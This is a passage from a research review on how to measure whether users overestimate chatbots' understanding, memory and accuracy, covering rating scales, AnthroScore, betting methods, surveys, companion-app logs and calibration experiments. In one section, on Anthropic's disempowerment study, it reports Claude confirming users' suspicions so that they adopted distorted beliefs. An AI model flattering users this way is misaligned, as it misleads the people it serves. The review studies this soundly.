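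Relationship researchers have a similar measure for couples. *Spanish adaptation of the perceived responsiveness and insensitivity scale* (Alonso-Ferres, Valor-Segura and Williamson, 2025) describes perceived partner responsiveness as how far someone feels understood, validated and cared for by an intimate partner. Crasta, Rogge and colleagues (2021) developed the original scale. According to their *PRI Handout*, clinics and non-profit researchers can use it for free, but a company would need the developers' written permission.

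Researchers now apply the same idea to chatbots, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*. In a couple, people who feel understood usually believe that their partner understands them, but people can also feel understood by a song without believing that it understands them. A high score for a chatbot is therefore evidence about the user's experience, and researchers would need to ask her separately what she thinks the chatbot understood.

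Attachment is even less closely tied to what users believe about an AI. Yang and Oshio's (2025) scale measures anxiety, such as needing emotional reassurance from an AI, and avoidance, meaning discomfort with getting close to one. A user could score high on either and still be right about everything the system can do.

### What people do with chatbots

The Behavioral AI Anthropomorphism Scale measures how people say they act towards a chatbot, rather than what they believe about it. Ibrahim, Telle and colleagues developed it with 933 English-speaking participants (*Gender similarity effects in human-AI interaction*, 2026). It covers socioemotional alignment and reciprocity, which roughly means treating the chatbot as a partner in give and take. A belief scale would miss behaviour of this general kind, such as apologising to a chatbot for a late reply while knowing that it hasn't been waiting.

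Ibrahim and colleagues split their sample at random so that they could look for factors and then test them on different people. Two factors fitted the data reasonably well:

| Statistic | Result | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.83 to 0.91 | Reliable |
| Omega, a related measure of reliability | 0.85 to 0.92 | Reliable |
| CFI | 0.966 | 1 is a perfect fit, and above 0.95 is usually considered good |
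| TLI | 0.949 | Same scale, just under the usual mark |
| RMSEA | 0.079 | 0 is a perfect fit, and 0.08 is a common upper limit |
| SRMR | 0.044 | 0 is a perfect fit, and below 0.08 is usually considered good |

It is less clear whether the behavioural scale measures something distinct from belief. Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with a scale of psychological anthropomorphism, the human qualities people ascribe to an AI. Their statistic, HTMT, estimates how strongly two scales would correlate without measurement error. It was 0.85, the stricter of the two usual limits for calling scales distinct. A correlation that high would mean the scales share about 72% of their variation. Still, adding the behavioural scale explained another 6 to 7 percentage points of the variation in trust, so it seems to measure something extra.

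People may misremember their own behaviour or make it sound better than it was, so reading what they typed is a useful check. Rapp, Boldi and colleagues (2023), in *How do people ascribe humanness to chatbots?*, coded 1,060 real conversations with a customer service chatbot according to whether users addressed it like a person or a machine. Users treated it as human to different degrees and in different respects, and this could change within a single conversation. A questionnaire at the end would not separate those changes. But Rapp and colleagues note that they studied users' behaviour and not their mental states, and people may be polite to a chatbot only out of habit.

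### AnthroScore

Software can also measure how human-like people make a chatbot sound when they write about it. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works on any English text, including a user's description of a chatbot. It uses a masked language model, a model trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap.

1. Find each sentence that mentions the chatbot, and replace the mention with a blank.
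2. Have the model calculate how probable each pronoun is as a filler for the blank.
3. Add up the probabilities of the human pronouns, such as "he" and "she", and separately those of the non-human ones, such as "it".
4. Divide the first sum by the second and take the natural logarithm.

For a sentence *s*, the score is

A(s) = ln(P_human ÷ P_non-human)

The score for a whole text is the average over its sentences. Here are two sentences with invented probabilities:

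| Sentence | P_human | P_non-human | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "____ remembered my sister's name" | 0.30 | 0.10 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| "I reinstalled ____ last night" | 0.02 | 0.20 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 |

A score of 0 means the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and a score of 1 means the human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely. The user who wrote these two sentences would average −0.60, even though in one of them the user treats the chatbot much like a person.

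To test the method, two of the researchers read 400 sentences without seeing the scores and marked the ones that contained anthropomorphism. After two rounds they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They were significantly more likely to have marked sentences with above-average scores.

This is good evidence that AnthroScore detects human-like framing, but framing can differ from belief. One of Cheng and colleagues' high-scoring examples begins "Large language models don't actually think", which denies that the models have a human capacity. The sentence presumably scores high because "he doesn't actually think" is a natural thing to write about a person.

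*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) uses a simpler version, which counts a text as anthropomorphic if any sentence scores above 0. By that test, the share of research abstracts with anthropomorphic language rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Standard jargon such as "learn" also raises scores, so the increase doesn't show that more researchers came to believe in human-like machines.

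### What people mean by "understands"

A user who moves the slider for "The system understood my needs" to 85 may literally believe that it did. She may be speaking figuratively, as drivers do when they say the satnav thinks they are in a field. Or she may have had no opinion until the slider appeared, and then picked a number that seemed fair.

Some evidence supports each of the less literal readings. Companion chatbot users in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) described deep attachment but denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities such as sentience. Some of their warmer statements were therefore probably figurative, although a person can deny that a chatbot is sentient and still overestimate how much it remembers.

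Respondents may also understand a word differently from the researcher. Weisman and colleagues expected "holding beliefs" to group with remembering and reasoning, since to a psychologist it means taking something to be true. It grouped with guilt and pride instead, and the researchers suspect that participants were thinking of moral convictions. "Understands me" seems at least as ambiguous, because it can mean following a sentence or sympathising with a person.

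The wording can also affect how literally people answer. An IDAQ question about whether a tree has a mind of its own calls for a considered opinion, while the newer Anthropomorphism Questionnaire covers everyday thoughts. One of its statements, quoted in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, describes sometimes wondering whether a computer is being slow on purpose because its owner shouted at it. Many people could agree with that statement and still rate every computer at zero for consciousness. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* draws the same contrast between abstract thinking about minds and intuitive everyday reactions.

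Chen and colleagues accept that people struggle to report their beliefs about the nature of AI accurately, and give this as a reason to ask about specific capacities. Specific questions help, but respondents could still take "remembering things" to mean remembering the last message or something from last year. Control items help identify unreliable answers. A respondent who rates cameras as quite lethargic is either using the word loosely or agreeing with every item, and her answers about robots may have the same problem.

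*Implicit measures of anthropomorphism* explores affective priming, which avoids direct questions. Researchers show people an image just before another task and look at how it changes their response. This may reveal an automatic reaction, for example to an animal that looks sad. But someone can have that reaction and reject the belief a second later, so priming can't replace asking users what they expect of the AI.

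Any large set of answers probably contains all three readings, but nobody can tell from the ratings alone how common each one is. A follow-up question about what the user expects the chatbot to do next would clarify which reading applies to many of the answers.

### From robots to chatbots, and from English to other languages

The fifth pair in the Godspeed Anthropomorphism questionnaire is about movement, so it has to be dropped for a text chatbot, leaving four. When a researcher asked whether the questionnaire was still appropriate for ChatGPT or Gemini, Bartneck replied that anthropomorphism applies to many technologies and suggested trying it. That is reasonable for a first look, but "humanlike" had a fairly concrete meaning when people were looking at a robot with a face. A current chatbot can write like a person and still have no memory of yesterday, so a user who rates it 5 for "humanlike"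 may be accurately describing its prose.

Two newer instruments fit better. The HRI Scale Database's *Partner Models for Speech* (2025) has 23 word pairs, such as "competent" and "incompetent", that measure what people believe about a conversation partner's ability to communicate. The pairs came from work on voice assistants such as Alexa. Fitrianie and colleagues wrote their questionnaire for both robots and chatbots, so none of the items mentions a body or a particular task. The long version has 90 items and the short version has 24. Respondents rate statements such as "I can rely on [agent's name]" from −3 to 3.

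Some Godspeed items also changed meaning when volunteers translated them. "Lifelike" became "realistisch" (realistic) in German. "Sensible", the opposite of "foolish", became words that mean "sensitive" in Dutch and Chinese. A Dutch user who gives a chatbot 5 on that item may be praising its tact rather than its judgment, so the score may not be comparable with an English user's.

Differences in IDAQ scores between countries are hard to interpret. In *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades*, average scores on a short form of the IDAQ were 38.4 out of 90 in Germany, 34.3 in Canada and 33.3 in Denmark. *Imagining Others' Minds* cites a study in which people in China and India scored higher on the IDAQ than people in the United States. People in these countries may see machines and animals differently, or they may read the questions and use the scale differently.

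To tell these explanations apart, researchers test for measurement invariance by checking whether people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers in both languages. Careful translation is a start, and *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Schöberl et al., 2025) provides one for German. AnthroScore is harder to adapt to other languages because it depends on English pronouns. The German word for a chatbot is grammatically masculine, so Germans call it "er", which also means "he", without implying that it is like a person.

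### Does any scale contain a yardstick?

None of these scales measures how far users overestimate an AI. If users rate a chatbot 80 out of 100 for understanding their goals, the score is the same whether it acted on those goals every time or hardly ever.

A rating scale can still show overestimation when the correct answer is its lowest point. If a product stores nothing between conversations, the correct rating for "remembers what I told it last month" is "not at all", and any higher rating overestimates the product's memory, provided the user means it literally. Scales can also show error when researchers randomly assign people to two versions of a chatbot with identical memory. If one group rates the chatbot's memory higher, at least one group is wrong, though the ratings alone don't show which is closer to the truth.

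Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues describe a study of empathy between people in which participants rated how another person was feeling. The researchers calculated "empathic accuracy" by comparing these ratings with the person's own. A developer could adapt this by having a chatbot estimate a user's mood while the user rates it privately. If the user also predicts how accurate the estimate will be, subtracting actual from predicted accuracy shows how far the user overestimated or underestimated the chatbot.

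### Predictions and bets

The same approach works for any behaviour that testers can stage. A researcher could replace the question "Does the chatbot remember things?" with "If 100 users mention an allergy and request a menu a month later, how many will get a menu that allows for it?" The answer converts to a probability, which the researcher can compare with the rate in test conversations.

A careless guess costs the user nothing, so researchers may want to pay for accuracy. One way is a quadratic scoring rule. The user reports a probability *r*, and the researcher then runs one test conversation. Let *x* be 1 if the chatbot allows for the allergy and 0 if it doesn't. The user receives a dollar minus a penalty of (r − x)². If she really believes the chance is *p*, she expects to lose

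p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on what she reports, and it is zero when r = p, so her expected penalty is lowest when she reports what she believes. If she believes 0.9, her expected penalty is 9 cents if she reports 0.9 and 18 cents if she reports 0.6.

A cautious person may still report a number closer to 0.5 than she believes, to avoid a large penalty. Asking her to choose between two bets avoids this problem. She can win $10 if the chatbot allows for the allergy, or $10 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. Suppose she prefers the chatbot bet when 50 balls are red and the bag when 70 are. If she has no preference at 60, she believes there is about a 60% chance that the chatbot will allow for the allergy. Because the prize is the same either way, her attitude to risk shouldn't affect the answer.

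Bets also help distinguish figurative language from literal belief. Someone who says a chatbot "really knows me", but puts only a 10% chance on it recalling her job next week, isn't overestimating its memory. Bets are less useful for beliefs that imply no particular behaviour by the chatbot, such as a belief that it is fond of her. A user with money at stake also probably thinks harder than she does during a conversation, so her bet may be better calibrated than the belief she acts on. Even without money at stake, prompted answers can differ from what people would say unprompted.

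The table leaves out automated tests of how human-like a model's replies are, such as the one in *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models* (2025), because these tests measure the model rather than its users.

| Instrument | What it measures | Can it show that a belief is too high? |
|---|---|---|
| Character comparisons (Gray and colleagues) | Which of two characters has more of a capacity | No, the scores are only relative |
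| Ratings of 40 capacities (Weisman and colleagues) | How far people think an entity has each capacity | Only where the correct answer is "not at all" |
| Godspeed Anthropomorphism (Bartneck) | General impression of a robot | No |
| IDAQ (*Who Sees Human?*) | A person's tendency to anthropomorphise | No, it isn't about a particular product |
| Perceived empathy (Schmidmaier and colleagues) | How empathetic and understanding a system seemed | No |
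| Partner responsiveness (Crasta and colleagues) | Feeling understood, validated and cared for | No, the feeling may involve no false belief |
| Behavioral AI Anthropomorphism Scale (Ibrahim and colleagues) | How people say they act towards chatbots | No |
| Coded conversations (Rapp and colleagues) | How people address a chatbot | No |
| AnthroScore (Cheng and colleagues) | Human-like framing in a text | No |
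| Empathic accuracy plus a user's prediction | Expected and actual accuracy about the user's mood | Yes |
| Prediction or bet | The probability a user gives to a specific behaviour | Yes, once testers have measured how often it happens |

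## What surveys and usage records show

The large surveys of people's beliefs about AI use rating scales and agree-or-disagree statements, not predictions or bets, so they mostly show how common a belief is. Their headline figures range from about a third to two thirds of people, and much of that spread comes from how researchers worded the question and whom they asked.

### How common the beliefs are

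In July 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed Americans about ChatGPT. Reinecke's *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* cites their main finding that 67% attributed some degree of phenomenal consciousness to it, meaning roughly that being ChatGPT feels like something. The figure is now dated, since the survey took place eight months after ChatGPT's launch.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults in July and August 2024 to rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). About 43% chose 1 and 57% chose a higher number, but the median answer was only 6. The 57% covers every answer from 2 to 100, and an answer of 2 may only mean that the person can't rule consciousness out. Scientists still disagree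 about whether it can be ruled out, so that answer is hard to call an overattribution.

Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the drop from 67% to 57% reflects differences between the two samples, so it would be a mistake to read it as growing scepticism. The 2024 study added a task in which participants took advice, but this doesn't explain the drop, because participants who rated ChatGPT before the task gave lower ratings (19 on average) than those who rated it afterwards (24).

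Ratings depend far more on which capacity people are asked about than on the year. The same 410 people also rated ChatGPT on 20 specific capacities. Ten of them, including memory, planning and reasoning, averaged 59 out of 100, while the other ten, including happiness, guilt and hope, averaged 12. Depending on which ten it cited, a newspaper could have used this sample to report either that Americans see a mind in ChatGPT or that they don't.

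The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations with people in more than 70 countries. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 36.3% of participants had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Because the question combines two experiences, someone who found a chatbot's reply sympathetic and someone who thought the chatbot was conscious would both say yes. Agnew, CIP's research director, describes the same result, from 1,023 people, as a third having considered that AI might be conscious, which is a much stronger claim than the question supports.

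CIP then asked what the AI had said or done to give that impression. Agnew reports that 49 participants agreed that it slowly changed its tone, 45 that it gave the feedback they expected, and 38 that it selected the tasks they needed. The last two sound more like descriptions of a useful product than of a conscious one. The question also asked about moments, and someone can have a strong impression that they stop believing a few hours later.

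CIP also found that one in five people would rely on an AI's emotional support even knowing that it isn't "genuine", so people can turn to a chatbot for comfort without wrongly believing that it cares about them. In addition, 56.6% trusted AI chatbots, while only 34.6% trusted the companies that make them. Some of those who trusted chatbots may only have meant that chatbots give good answers. Others may have meant that the chatbot is on their side, whatever the company wants, which is a belief that testers could check.

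The newest poll, run by Elon University, covers people who already use AI for emotional or social purposes. Between 18 and 22 May 2026, the polling firm YouGov screened US adults who use the internet and gave the full questionnaire to 1,000 such users (Rainie and Husser, 2026, *The Rise of AI Companions*). After weighting, these users made up 27% of the adults screened. Of the 1,000 users, 43% agreed that AI understands them, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% said the relationship was "more complicated" than that (Elon University, 2026).

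Elon University also reports that 39% agreed that AI "understands me better than most people", only four percentage points fewer than agreed with a much weaker statement. The drop would probably have been bigger if respondents had been comparing the chatbot's comprehension with that of their friends. Some of them seem to have been thinking of kindness. In the published written answers, one person says AI is very understanding of their hardships and does not judge them. Another trusts it because "he's completely aware of who I am", which sounds like a literal claim that the AI knows them.

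In the poll, 27% of American adults online used AI for emotional or social purposes, and 39% of those users thought it understood them better than most people do. That is about 10.5% of all American adults online. The pollsters didn't put the statement to the other 73%, some of whom might have agreed.

| Survey | Date and sample | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | July 2023, US | Is ChatGPT conscious, from 1 to 100? | 67% above 1 |
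| Colombatto and colleagues | July–August 2024, 410 US adults | Same question | 57% above 1, median 6 |
| CIP | 2025, 1,023 people, worldwide | Has an AI ever truly understood your emotions or seemed conscious? | 36.3% yes |
| Elon University | May 2026, 1,000 US adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes | AI "understands me better than most people" | 39% agreed |

None of these questions comes with a correct answer to check responses against. The Elon poll came closest with the statement that AI "learns from its encounters with me", which is true of some products and false of others. Rainie and Husser also asked in the poll which chatbot people used most, so a researcher could in principle compare the answers with what each product stores, although users can often switch memory features off.

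People who use companion chatbots may see AI differently from people who don't. Guingrich and Graziano compared the two groups, and Colombatto and colleagues cite their work as showing that people who rate an AI as more human-like also tend to have a better impression of it and better social health. In the 2024 study, people's ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness were about 4.5 points higher for each step on an eight-step scale of how often they used social AI such as Replika or Character.AI. How often they used ordinary chatbots, including ChatGPT itself, made no detectable difference.

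### Which beliefs go with taking advice

The advice task in the 2024 study tested whether any of these beliefs affect what people do. Participants answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let Colombatto and colleagues control its accuracy.

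Participants were right 62.7% of the time before seeing the advice, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. When the two conflicted, participants switched in 58% of cases. Their final accuracy was 63.1%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. This is expected because each question had two possible answers, so exactly one side was right in any disagreement. Since both sides were about equally accurate overall, the advice was right in only about half of the disagreements.

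People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often. Among those who credited it with little experience, such as happiness or fear, a 10-point higher intelligence rating was associated with switching to its advice about 3 percentage points more often. Higher experience ratings were weakly associated with taking its advice less often. The results were strong evidence against the common worry that people who think an AI is conscious will defer to it more.

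People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow it more. A developer who asked users only about trust would have worried about a belief that wasn't linked to following the advice more.

These results may not apply to other kinds of advice. Colombatto and colleagues point out that emotions may matter more when the question is about a relationship or mental health, which are the cases people worry about with companion chatbots. The study also doesn't show that participants overestimated ChatGPT. The real ChatGPT would probably have done much better than 62.5% on country populations, so someone who switched may have held a sensible belief about ChatGPT and been misled about where the advice came from. More worryingly, participants whose advice happened to be more accurate were no more willing to take it,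 and acceptance didn't fall between the first 20 questions and the last 20. However, participants were told only whether they had remembered ChatGPT's last choice, not whether that choice was correct.

### Character.AI users

Usage records show what people typed to a chatbot, rather than what they tell a researcher afterwards. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the Elon poll of the same title, used both a survey and chat records. The survey covered 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI, and 237 of them also donated chats, totalling 464,687 messages.

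| Evidence of companionship | Share |
|---|---|
| Chose it as their main purpose from a fixed list | 11.8% of 1,131 |
| Used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship | 51.0% of 1,131 |
| Donated at least one chat that software classified as companionship | 92.9% of 237 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that companionship is more common than users' stated motives suggest. That seems right, but some of the difference comes from how each measure was designed. The first question allowed only one answer, so a user who came mainly for fun and partly for company could not report the company. The second asked for a few keywords and gave "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, two of which suggest companionship, according to the supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. The third measure counts companionship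 if it appears in just one of the chats a person donated.

A follow-up on the same platform, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), also asked participants to rate how much they used Character.AI for each of four purposes, so they could report more than one.

Even a complete set of chats would not establish what users believe. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68% of the donated sessions. In one example from the supplement, the user and the chatbot play a prince and a goblin girl who have swapped bodies and talk about their feelings for each other. As with ELIZA's users, the log would look the same whether the person believed the character's affection was real or was only playing along.

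The 237 participants who donated chats were not typical either. They had used Character.AI for longer than the other participants, were more often single, told chatbots more about themselves and had lower well-being. They also chose which chats to donate and could remove sensitive parts.

### Problematic conversations with Claude

A company can study its logs without relying on volunteers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a person comes to hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

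The analysis had several steps:

1. A small Claude model discarded conversations with no relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger Claude model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment, and for four factors that might make it worse, including emotional attachment and treating the AI as an authority.
3. The same model wrote summaries of what the user and Claude did.
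4. Software grouped similar summaries, so that the researchers could read descriptions of the groups rather than users' messages.

Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Most commonly, a user looked for confirmation of a suspicion, Claude gave it, and the user built on it.

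The distorted beliefs were most often about what some other person was thinking and only occasionally about Claude, so these rates don't measure overattribution. The study is more useful here for showing how little can be inferred from a user's words. The researchers gave "you understand me better than anyone" as an example of moderate attachment, which they describe as a strong bond that substitutes for other relationships. But 39% of the people in the Elon poll agreed with nearly the same sentence. Either a large minority of them are strongly attached or, as seems more likely, the sentence is weaker evidence of attachment than the researchers assumed.

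In one group of severe cases, users had given the AI a name, an anniversary and a shared history, and kept "memory files" to preserve its identity between sessions. These users apparently knew that the chatbot would otherwise forget, but over half of them said the relationship was real and not role-play, and they may have been wrong about whether the AI loved them.

Software can also confuse the user's role with the AI's. Sharma and colleagues' classifier was meant to find users who submit to the AI and call it "Master", but it also flagged conversations in which users made the AI call *them* "Master". Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

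They then looked at over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, which makes sense, since someone newly convinced of a conspiracy thinks the chatbot helped them uncover it. Users who had acted against their own values on Claude's advice gave a much smaller share of thumbs up than average, often because they already regretted it. In one group of these cases, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

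Satisfaction scores are a poor way to find overestimation, because users sometimes give a thumbs up to distorted answers. These ratings don't show that users wanted distortion, since nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Anthropic's own preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them, did no better. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose among 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the share of disempowering replies hardly changed.

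### Grief after an update

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to minors. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for all users without warning. Companions that had flirted back now said "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, examined 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Daily posts rose from about 24 positive and 23 negative before the change to 60 positive and 141 negative afterwards. The share of negative posts didn't rise at the same time of year in 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal of erotic role-play very probably caused the increase.

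In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports on a larger version of this research, which covered 54,861 posts and added the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, when many ChatGPT users found the new model colder. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. The earlier paper's daily counts put Replika's starting share nearer 25%, so the size of the rise evidently depends on how researchers select and label posts. About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed loss, and 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Such words don't amount to a diagnosis, and people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably keener on it than most users.

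Many users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that users form a picture of a particular companion, and grieve if an update changes it so much that they no longer recognise it as the same companion. These users hadn't necessarily overestimated anything, since the company had changed how the companion behaved. They may have overestimated how far they could count on it to stay the same, but nobody had asked them about that before the update.

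De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. On a scale up to 100, the users expected to mourn Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47). They expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing Replika, so Replika stood out for the grief they expected rather than the disappointment. In another survey, 101 users said they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close relative. The researchers recruited both groups from online Replika communities and don't claim that either group represents people in general.

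### Is this attachment?

Psychologists use "attachment" for something more specific than missing a product. An article from Harvard lists four markers:

- wanting to stay close to someone
- distress at separation
- turning to them for comfort under stress
- drawing enough security from them to go out and explore the world

De Freitas argues, based partly on a study of 14 Replika users, that users of companion chatbots show all four. A 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies and concluded that the evidence does not establish true attachment.

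The evidence for distress is fairly good, because users suffered a real loss when Replika was updated. The fourth marker requires evidence that people cope better or try more things because the companion is there, and grief is not evidence of either. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) grant that chatbots can seem supportive and share some features of close relationships, such as frequent and varied conversation, which is compatible with the review's conclusion.

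Other reviews also find the research thin. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* covers eight studies of emotional dependence on AI. Only three measured it as an emotional relationship, while the other five treated it as an addiction, even though they were studying attachment. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) graded 22 empirical papers on related topics, rating 16 as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate. Yan graded them alone and didn't keep a full record of the searches, so another reader might well have graded them differently. For now, the caution about the word "attachment" in the review of 12 studies seems right, though users were clearly upset about more than a missing feature.

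### Cause and effect

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* also reports that people who see an AI as sentient or warm are more likely to have problems with their use of it. But heavy use may make the AI seem warmer, or loneliness may cause both.

The Character.AI results have the same weakness. Users who named companionship as their main purpose had lower well-being, although people who used the chatbots more intensively overall had higher well-being. People with fewer friends were also more likely to seek companionship there, so lower well-being may be a reason for using a companion as well as a result. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed people twice and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. Because the use came first, the later unhappiness is less likely to have caused it. But a divorce shortly before the first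 survey, for example, could still have led to the companionship use, the reduced contact and the lower well-being.

Even a trend in usage logs can be misleading. Sharma and colleagues found that potential disempowerment became more common in rated conversations during 2025, especially from about June. Newer models may have been partly responsible, since the increase began around the time of a release. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or Claude may have made fewer simple errors, so that fewer people complained about them and the worrying conversations became a larger share of those rated.

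The update studies come closest to an experiment, because a company changed the product for reasons unrelated to any one user's state of mind. They are good evidence that the change upset people, but not that a mistaken belief made it worse. Replika's users reacted more strongly to an update that came without notice than ChatGPT's users did to GPT-5, which OpenAI announced in advance. The lack of warning may explain the difference, but so may the fact that Replika sells intimacy and ChatGPT mostly doesn't. A company could test whether warnings help by telling a random half of its users, well before an update, that their companion's personality may change, and then comparing how the two halves react.

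## Beliefs checked against what the system knows and stores

A small group of studies directly measures how far users' beliefs are wrong, which surveys and usage records can't show. Participants estimate how likely an AI's answer is to be right, and the researchers check the answer. This method covers only a narrow part of what people mean by "understands".

The evidence about memory is weaker, because researchers interviewed some users about their beliefs and examined the stored data of others.

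### Can people tell when an answer is wrong?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 US adults judge answers from three language models. The procedure had three steps:

1. The researchers gave a model a question and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. This is the model's own confidence, which chatbots don't normally display.
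2. They had the model write an explanation of its answer.
3. They showed a participant the question and the explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

One question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity and added a few sentences about momentum. A participant who had forgotten school physics could judge the answer only by how convincing those sentences sounded.

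The researchers used two statistics to compare confidence with accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from the truth. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|

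AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the AUC is the chance that the person was more confident in the right one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose an invented user judges ten answers:

| Her confidence | Answers | Number right | Share right | Difference |
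|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 67% | 23 points |
| 60% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 35 points |

Her ECE is 0.6 × 0.23 + 0.4 × 0.35, or 0.28. For the AUC, five right answers and five wrong ones make 25 pairs. She was more confident in the right answer in 12 pairs, more confident in the wrong one in 2, and equally confident in 11. Her AUC is (12 + 5.5) ÷ 25, or 0.70.

If someone tells her that she is too trusting and she lowers every estimate by 28 points, her ECE falls to about 0.06 but her AUC stays at 0.70. A general warning can improve calibration without helping anyone spot a wrong answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

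Unlike the signed gap, ECE also does not show direction, so a user who trusts an AI too little can have the same ECE as one who trusts it too much.

In Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. They did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | Questions | Answers right | AUC for people | AUC for the model's own confidence |
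|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice, academic and professional | 55% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice, academic and professional | 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia with short answers | 63% | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The models' internal probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, but participants couldn't get it from the explanations. Participants were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they were overconfident. For GPT-3.5, participants' expected calibration error was about 0.29, whether or not they thought they knew the subject well.

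The size of that overestimate depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. They deliberately spread the questions across levels of model confidence, so many were hard for the models. Expecting a chatbot to get most trivia questions right may have been sensible for trivia in general but badly wrong for this set. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, announced that people "generally overestimate" the accuracy of these models, which is a broader claim than the experiment can support. The AUC result is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, because uniform overconfidence doesn't lower a person's AUC.

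The participants also knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, theirs was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39%.

Experts may be better judges. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments, and human experts rated the difficulty and feasibility of each prediction. These ratings tracked the models' accuracy better than the models' own confidence did, the reverse of what Steyvers and colleagues found. But the two results are compatible. The experts judged how hard a question was in a field they knew, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly judged an explanation in an unfamiliar field. *SciPredict* also used the confidence that models stated, which can be less accurate than their internal probabilities.

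### Longer explanations and more honest ones

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed the confidence and length of the explanations. Each began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Some ended there, while others went on to give a short or long explanation. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words, a typical short one had 34, and the statements alone had about nine.

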